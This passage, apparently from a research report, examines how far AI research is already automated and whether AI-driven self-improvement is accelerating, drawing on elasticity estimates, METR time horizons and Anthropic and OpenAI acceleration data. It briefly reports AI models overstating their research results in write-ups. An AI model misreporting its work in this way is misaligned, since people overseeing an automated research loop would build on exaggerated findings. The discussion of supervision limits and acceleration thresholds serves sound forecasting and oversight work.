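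Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, in which research needs experiments close in size to the largest models. Such experiments get more expensive as the models grow, even though each unit of computing power gets cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which experiments and labour are perfect complements.

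The second result is less reliable than the first. The companies don't publish their research computing, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The method is supposed to use variation in two inputs, but this assumption holds one of them constant, the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The ratio is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

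The first result is not secure either. With data from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49. Pricing computing power differently gives 0.89, which is below the dividing line, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar. Their study shows how much depends on the value of σ but doesn't establish which side of the line it is on.

A σ below 1 would not necessarily make the loop harmless or slow. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case equivalent to σ = 0.83, in which unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress about 30-fold before the shortage of experiments stopped further gains. If both inputs have equal weight and σ is 0.5, the maximum speedup is only twofold.

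Eth and Davidson suggest that better algorithms could get around the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability. It fails if they need experiments near the frontier, because the same algorithms also make frontier models more capable. The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments predict results in large models.

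### Progress that appears only at scale

Some evidence suggests that they often do not. An influential estimate held that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and measured how much computing each one saved. Together, the innovations reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for innovations they did not test brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

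They then checked whether the savings grow with scale. For most innovations they do not. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. To reach an easy level of accuracy, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a Transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to about 10^22 operations, the scale they take as typical of notable models in 2023 (the very largest training runs of that year used far more):

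| Innovation | Computing saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All other innovations they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both save more at larger scales. So some of the progress that looks like a steady flow of new ideas came from one old idea becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too.

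This affects r because efficiency growth is its numerator. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a small scale of 10^16 operations, the total gain could be only about 20-fold. Measured in logarithms, that is 37% of the gain at the 2023 scale. With the same growth in research input, if r were 1 for a company that had kept scaling up, it would be 0.37 for one that had stayed at the small scale. If a company's stock of chips stopped growing today, its r would not fall that far, because it would keep the full benefit of the Transformer at its present scale. But its future efficiency gains would be smaller than the historical trend implies.

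The measured rate also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues take a series of increasingly large Transformers, all with a refinement that halves the computing they need. The series' efficiency improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, because it always needs half as much computing as they do.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues made the earlier estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They looked for changes in how performance scales and judged them negligible. They fitted equations to the results of published models, whereas Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled comparisons, which are better evidence about causes. But Gundlach and colleagues' models had at most 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure extrapolates to training runs vastly larger than any they tested. That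 figure is also sensitive to small errors in the slope for LSTMs. Their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and did not test improvements in training data.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress so far has favoured large scales but question whether it has to. Companies looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have ever more chips. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips might look for different ones, as some university laboratories do now. Nobody has tested how much progress that search could produce.

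### Multiplying along the loop

Estimates of r measure only part of the loop's strength while people still do much of the research. The framework of Cunningham and colleagues adds the missing parts. In it, algorithmic efficiency affects its own improvement through two paths. On the direct path, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, with a strength of 1 − β. On the indirect path, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The strength of this path is the product of the elasticities of its three steps, κ × ε × λ.

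Growth accelerates if the two paths together exceed 1:

(1 − β) + κελ > 1

Moving 1 − β to the other side and dividing by β gives

r × κ × ε > 1

Here κ is the number of points an AI model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). Cunningham and colleagues put it at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They take this number from the effect of extra training compute and assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The two effects can differ if algorithms help more at large scales.

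For r they use 1, because efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. The last quantity, ε, is the proportional increase in research productivity per index point. The condition becomes

1 × 6.5 × ε > 1

so ε must be at least 0.154, which is the threshold of about 15% per point.

Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly over 16 index points, that is (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

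### How solid is the gap between 9% and 15%?

An average of 9% per point does not rule out that the latest models are already at the threshold, because the gain per point may have risen over time. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by only 17% in total, when AI was still a modest help to programmers. The last eight must then have raised it 3.4-fold to make up the fourfold increase, which is the 15% per point that the condition requires.

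Also, the engineers were rating Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. This mismatch probably doesn't change the conclusion, because a fourfold gain would meet the threshold only if the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview were 9 points or less.

Other problems make 9% look too high. Technical workers in a METR survey also reported their own gains, but put them at only 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be 2% to 4% per point. Research also speeds up less than engineers do if experiments take as long as before. If labour has a third of the weight in research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises that effort by a factor of 1.6, or about 3% per point.

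The threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. The table shows how the threshold changes with the growth of efficiency if research input triples every year. The tenfold estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues also list, comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

| Yearly growth of efficiency | Return to research r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
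| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% per point would already be enough.

Research input has changed as well. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. Total research input may therefore be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower r unless efficiency growth has risen too. The calibration combines an efficiency estimate published in 2024 with a productivity estimate from 2026, and the research process changed a great deal in between.

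A second way to estimate ε does not rely on surveys. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, a 1% increase in the supply of AI labour raises research effort by 1% times the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite results which imply that one index point is worth 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI. Multiplying this figure by the spending share gives ε. At 30%, the loop would reach the threshold once AI accounted for about half of all research spending, but at 15% it would fall just short even if AI took the whole budget. No company publishes this share, though it would be among the most informative numbers.

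Based on the September 2026 calibration, the loop was probably below the threshold on average over the previous year and a half, but neither its current strength nor its distance from the threshold is known to within a factor of two.

The revenue loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe can only add to the total, but estimating its strength requires five more elasticities. The effect of AI on economic output is especially hard to estimate. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

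### A narrow acceleration

The condition r × κ × ε > 1 applies only to the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms. These capabilities can accelerate while the broad capabilities that raise economic output do not.

For example, suppose the strengths of the two paths back to algorithmic efficiency add up to 1.2, so each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by 15%. Suppose also that every 1% gain in efficiency reduces the next gain's effect on broad capabilities by 0.3%. Over a doubling, that effect shrinks by 19%, so the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 7% even though algorithms are improving faster. In general, broad capabilities accelerate only if the loop's total strength exceeds 1 by more than the rate at which the benefit weakens. Here it exceeds 1 by 0.2, which is less than the weakening rate of 0.3.

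The benefit could weaken if broad capabilities depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to show up in software, games and mathematics as well as AI research, but messier fields to lag behind.

The separation might not last, because a system that only optimises benchmarks could still discover a method that lets AI learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce. Until then, an index of many different benchmarks could understate the acceleration, because the abilities that drive the loop are only part of what it measures.

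## Measured task automation and controlled tests of AI researchers

The most direct way to measure how much of AI research is already automated is to list its tasks and judge how much of each one AI now does. Estimates of the return to research do not provide this information.

### Inventories of research work

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. It is too coarse for AI research, as Epoch AI explains in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The first task listed for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

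Epoch AI therefore compiled its own list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "run" category, for example, includes watching training runs for faults, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping the public service stable. If AI seemed likely to take over two parts of a task at very different times, Epoch AI listed them separately. It then rated each task from 0 to 5:

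| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up | The same work as before |
| 2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| 3 | Does large parts | Direct it closely, make the decisions and join the parts together |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
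| 5 | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Only level 5 comes close to φ, the share of work that AI can do without a human.

Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and the list a first attempt. The list describes how people do research, and AI might work differently. For instance, AI systems that share their results directly may never need to write a memo summarising them, so that task could stay at level 0 even if AI closes the loop.

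Anthropic has built a larger inventory of its own work. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its model R&D into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The rise from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026 comes from this inventory. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure together with measures of how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

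*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's word for this kind of work, "leads", is also Epoch AI's name for level 4. A person still supervises this work, so 26% is an upper limit on the share that AI does alone, and the true share could be far lower.

The average category accounts for about 0.26% of staff time, so the rise equals almost 95 average categories reaching level 4 in five months. That is fast, but a cut-off can make steady progress look sudden. A category adds its full weight to the share only when it reaches level 4, so going from level 1 to level 3 has no effect. If many categories were just below level 4 in March, a modest improvement in AI could have moved them all to level 4 at once.

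The bigger problem is that Anthropic has published neither the list of categories nor their ratings. The other 74% of the work could consist of many tasks that AI will soon lead, or it could include a few that everything else depends on. As in the six-task pipeline, a single essential task that only people can do keeps the loop from closing, and readers can't tell from the total whether such a task exists.

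Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data so that they can monitor these measurements, but the evidence they see may not be published. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the company-wide speed-up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

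### What companies could report

Public knowledge of AI research automation depends almost entirely on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measurements that would give a fuller picture, but they stress that none is reliable alone.

One measure is the capital share, the percentage of R&D spending that goes to computing power. It should rise when machines replace staff, but it can also rise for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $300 million on researchers and $700 million on computing, a capital share of 70%. If it spends another $500 million on computing to run larger experiments, the share rises to 80%, even though AI does no more of the research than before.

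Another of the 14, the distribution of computing power, would remove the ambiguity by separating the computing power used for experiments and training from that used to run AI workers. It would also give Cunningham and colleagues a number they need to estimate how much each gain in AI capability speeds up research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think both measurements are fairly easy for companies to collect. Because the figures are commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals.

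A third measurement is a list of what AI systems may do without human approval. Unlike the 26% figure, such a list would help distinguish level 4 from level 5. If a model can start a small experiment by itself but needs a person's approval for a large training run, people are still part of the loop for large runs, whatever share of the work the model leads. Companies could also use time-tracking software to record how much of their time researchers spend checking AI's work.

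### How METR measures a time horizon

METR calculates its time horizon by testing AI models on tasks with known human completion times, so it needs no ratings. According to Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them. One task, which takes a human programmer about eight hours, is to write custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. In the January 2026 version of the test, the completion times for 96 tasks come from timed attempts by skilled professionals.

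METR then has each AI model attempt the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^b)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person T hours, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of T at which p is 50%. The table shows two made-up models, both with a horizon of 16 hours.

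| Length of task for a person | Success if b = 1 | Success if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% | 33% |

Two models can have the same headline figure even if one succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks and the other reaches that rate only on one-hour tasks. The second would be a much less dependable assistant for ordinary work. According to Chan, Padarath and colleagues, the most advanced model in March 2026 had an 80% success rate on 70-minute tasks.

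Reliability matters because research consists of many steps. If a project needs eight successful steps in a row and an AI manages each one 80% of the time, it completes the project only 17% of the time. It does much better if it notices its own failures and tries again, so being able to check its work can matter as much as being able to do it.

The horizon's growth is better established than its exact level. It doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval: 107 to 161 days). The faster rate is equivalent to about sevenfold growth a year, with an interval of roughly fivefold to elevenfold.

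Newer models are almost too capable for the test to measure. According to Anthropic, which documented Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, METR found that the model could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

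### What the horizon leaves out

A good score on METR's tasks does not show that AI can handle the rest of a researcher's job. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small language model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, without a clear criterion for success. METR's time horizon also does not measure research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth trying, because such decisions can be hard without taking long.

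The choice of tasks affects the result too. METR's tests put the horizon of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at about two hours, but Anthropic found a different length for 50% success in its records of customer use. Customers choose their own tasks and presumably avoid those they expect the model to fail. Both numbers are valid, because a horizon depends on the set of tasks as well as the model. Nobody has measured a horizon on a representative sample of the work inside an AI company.

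A horizon also does not measure a share of the work, and Tadepalli's conversion of horizons into shares depends heavily on which task data is used.

### Engineering and discovery

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic cites a benchmark that requires AI to reproduce published research results. The success rate was about 20% in 2024, and fifteen months later AI had saturated the benchmark. Finding something new is harder to test, because the testers need a discovery that the model can't already know.

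Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports such a test, in which Epoch AI examined whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

A result of 15% could still be useful if AI can produce such gains cheaply and they add up. Seven different improvements of that size would roughly match the human discovery. But if every attempt produces the same easy improvement, more attempts add nothing. A test built around a single discovery can't distinguish these cases, but repeating it on several discoveries and combining the models' best ideas would help.

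The models' write-ups also overstated their results. This is a serious weakness in an automated loop, where later research builds on earlier reports. Without people to catch the exaggeration, a company's AI could use its next round of experiments to extend a method that barely works.

Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are not evidence that they could have invented it. Any test of this kind works only until the models' training data include the discovery, so evaluators need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries.

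Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering on two of them, but the researchers who had originally answered those questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who have already answered a question may be stricter judges than ordinary reviewers. Even so, the agents' competent engineering and inadequate research fit what AI researchers expected when interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024). They thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas, and named reasoning, originality and reliability as the main difficulties.

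These failures contrast with Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which AI agents far outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem. People had written the scoring rules, so the agents could try many ideas and keep whatever raised the score. This only partly explains the difference, because the gain from a new training method is also measurable. Perhaps the agents could make progress on the safety problem through a long series of small adjustments, while the training method required one unusual idea. If so, how much of AI research can be automated soon depends on how much of its progress comes from small adjustments, which is still disputed.

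Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The pipeline did not have to produce a better AI model. They also cite a less favorable result from OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, in which the model failed some research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Debugging is engineering, so AI's weaknesses are not limited to choosing ideas.

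Epoch AI has also tested AI on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the same standards as human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. When one Epoch AI researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

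The 65% is an average of partial marks, so it could mean that AI finishes about two thirds of the tasks and fails the rest, or that it does about two thirds of every task and finishes none. Many tasks would no longer need a person in the first case, but people would still have to complete all of them in the second.

### Trials with people in them

Most of these tests have AI work alone, while companies mostly use it together with people. The best-known experiment on people working with AI is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, when AI was much weaker. It covered 246 tasks from the projects of 16 experienced open-source developers, and METR decided at random whether the developers could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

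In a follow-up with tools from late 2025, METR no longer found a slowdown. It estimated that developers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, although the uncertainty range included no effect. Many developers also held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. Trials of this kind get harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

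The gap between what developers believed and what happened still matters because companies continue to rely on staff surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, warns that such surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers. It adds that Anthropic's argument does not account for the possibility that research accelerates substantially before AI can do all of it.

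Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend comparing people alone, AI alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Comparing mixed teams with people alone measures how much AI helps, while comparing them with AI alone measures how much people still add. The second comparison matters more for closure, because if mixed teams did no better than AI alone, the people would be dispensable for those tasks. The interpretation also depends on whether the people correct the AI's errors or do a separate part of the work.

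### One workflow, many shares

The published figures for Anthropic show how far apart different measures of automation can be.

| What the measure counts | Figure | People's role |
|---|---|---|
| Approved code that AI wrote, May 2026 | More than 80% | Choose the work and approve it |
| R&D work that AI leads, weighted by staff time, August 2026 | 26% | Supervise |
| Hours of interactive AI agents compared with employees' hours, August 2026 | 6 to 1, or 86% of all hours | Direct and monitor the agents |
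| Work in which employees use AI, from an earlier staff survey | 60% | Do the work with AI's help |

The ratio of hours comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) and covers the whole company, not only its researchers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* reports the survey. The figures are compatible because each has a different denominator.

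A hypothetical workflow shows how this happens. Its ten tasks take people 100 hours in total. Eight are short, at five hours each, and two are long, at 30 hours each. AI takes over the short tasks, but a person spends an hour checking each result. The short tasks needed engineers, who cost $100 an hour, while the long ones need senior researchers, who cost $200 an hour. The agents try several approaches in parallel and run for 408 hours.

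| How the share is counted | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 80% |
| Hours that people originally needed | 40% |
| Original labour cost | 25% |
| Hours that people spend on each task now | 12% |
| Agent hours as a share of all hours worked | 86% |

People now spend 68 hours on the workflow instead of 100, so the same staff can complete it 1.47 times as often. This 47% improvement is the same in every row, even though an 80% share suggests near-complete automation and a 12% share suggests a minor convenience.

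The figure is 12% because staff now spend less time on the tasks that AI has taken over. The eight short tasks used to take 40 of 100 hours and now take 8 of 68. An inventory that weights tasks by current staff time will therefore understate automation, and the error grows as AI improves. Weights from a fixed starting date avoid this, but they gradually stop matching the work people do. A company that reports a share should state which weights it uses.

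### From a share to a threshold

The models' thresholds also use different units. In the amplification example, the critical share was 50% of tasks. The made-up workflow is well above that at 80% of tasks, but someone who had only the figure of 40% by hours would conclude that it was below. Counting by tasks is correct in the amplification example only because it assumes that every task gives and receives the same amount of help. If the two long tasks contributed most of the progress, they would need more weight.

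Tadepalli's model uses working hours, so the 40% figure is the right input. The 13% and 20% thresholds in Davidson and colleagues' growth model are shares of cost across all sectors and across all chip research, so no figure from inside one AI company corresponds to either.

Supervision is a further difficulty that converting the units does not solve. Suppose AI later leads all ten tasks, but checking still takes a fifth of the time people originally needed. AI's share at level 4 is then 100% by any count based on the original tasks. People still spend 20 hours on each round, however, so a fixed staff can complete at most five times as many rounds as before. To go beyond that, the time spent on supervision has to keep shrinking. This limit is already noticeable at Anthropic, where Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything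 their agents produce. If the agents' output doubled, reading it would take the entire week.

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, considers AI research at the leading company fully automated if progress would slow by less than 25% after the company dismissed all its technical staff. At an earlier milestone, which Cotra calls adequacy, AI could make at least some progress without those staff. Adequacy corresponds to closure, and full automation adds a requirement on the speed of progress.

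No company will run that experiment on its entire staff, but a company could estimate the outcome from how often supervisors prevent a serious mistake. Suppose a research project has ten steps, an uncaught serious error at any step ruins it, and supervisors currently catch every serious error. The next table shows how many projects would succeed without supervision.

| Steps at which supervisors catch a serious error | Projects that succeed without supervisors | Loss of output |
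|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% |
| 3% | 74% | 26% |
| 5% | 60% | 40% |
| 30% | 3% | 97% |

All four companies could report that AI leads 100% of their research, but only the first would meet Cotra's definition. In this example, the definition requires an error rate below about 2.8% per step, or about 0.3% for a project with 100 steps. The calculation leaves out the time saved on supervision and the possibility that AI catches its own errors, both of which would reduce the loss.

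Companies could collect most of the data for such an estimate during ordinary work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measurements, including the proportion of AI-generated code and analyses that turn out to have defects, broken down by how closely people had checked them. If lightly checked work had barely more defects than closely checked work of the same difficulty, that would be better evidence that closure is approaching than a rise in the share of work that AI leads.

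## Acceleration observed inside AI companies, and what forecasters make of it

Tests of individual models can't show how fast a whole company is improving its AI. The best evidence on that comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

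Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and its relation to messier work is unclear.

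### How solid the factor of two is

The published case for acceleration relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, models' scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR says the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

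Progress may instead have jumped once and then continued much as before. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model family larger than Opus, its previous largest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

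A mixture of the two is still possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well. The table lists the main estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
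| AECI, with a separate jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

All of these figures are above 1, so some acceleration is likely. Whether it is closer to 1.4 or 2 is much less certain, especially because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

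People were still essential throughout. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If the estimate is right, Anthropic roughly doubled its speed without fully automating its research and development.

### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and according to METR, the company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Outsiders would need these numbers to estimate the return to research and the strength of the feedback loop.

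One of the most important findings, reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), is that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Because of the redactions, the public can't see which bottlenecks METR considered or how close they were.

METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about how to combine it.

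METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Anthropic's own threshold

The factor of two has a formal role at Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from AI, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

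- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

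Anthropic's earlier statements were more cautious in public than in private. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

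In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Whether Anthropic meets the first condition could depend on the baseline. The policy uses the fastest rate sustained before AI helped much, while METR's comparison uses the average from March 2024 to October 2025. The AECI trend is now about 29 points a year, so the earlier average was about 15. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year without much help from AI, the current rate would be only 1.6 times the baseline.

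The policy threshold also differs from closure, self-sustaining acceleration and a finite-time singularity because it compares the current pace of progress with the past pace. A company whose pace had doubled would meet it even if progress was about to slow down, while a company whose pace had risen by only half would not, even if progress was about to accelerate explosively. The threshold makes sense as a trigger for precautions because it relies on something a company can observe.

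### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of a different measure of progress, pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki proposed using this measure to compare developers and set shared safety standards.

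overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses are logarithms of a quantity called perplexity. If they are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 37%, compared with 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the later model.

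In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from a loss of 0.76, reaching 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

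But the factor of seven is high partly because earlier progress was slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If the loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in autumn 2026, it fell by an average of about 0.043 a year. The recent rate is less than four times that average.

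gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't need AI researchers. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, when the loss began to fall quickly, as the result of two years of research.

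This explanation fits the timing, and it would be unwise to treat the sevenfold figure as evidence of a feedback loop without ruling this explanation out. If it is correct, the loss should start falling more slowly within a few models as the backlog of ideas runs out, unless AI has begun to supply new ideas as quickly as OpenAI uses up the old ones.

The measurement also has problems. Models split text into pieces called tokens, and OpenAI changed how it does this between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method produced 10% fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for this, a model's loss per token would be about 11% higher even if it predicted the same text equally well. That would hide some of the early progress and make the later acceleration look larger. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Don't Worry About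 the Vase doubts that this explains the result.

Even an accurate loss record leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Progress could therefore speed up or slow down considerably without the loss changing.

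### What Anthropic says about algorithms

Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more to recent growth in capabilities than computing power has. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

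This agrees with METR's finding that training compute does not explain the acceleration. It doesn't show that progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments and AI agents. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Some apparent algorithmic progress may also come from growing scale, as the comparison of Transformers with older networks showed. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that this weakens the case for a software explosion but argues that the effect is probably small in companies' own figures.

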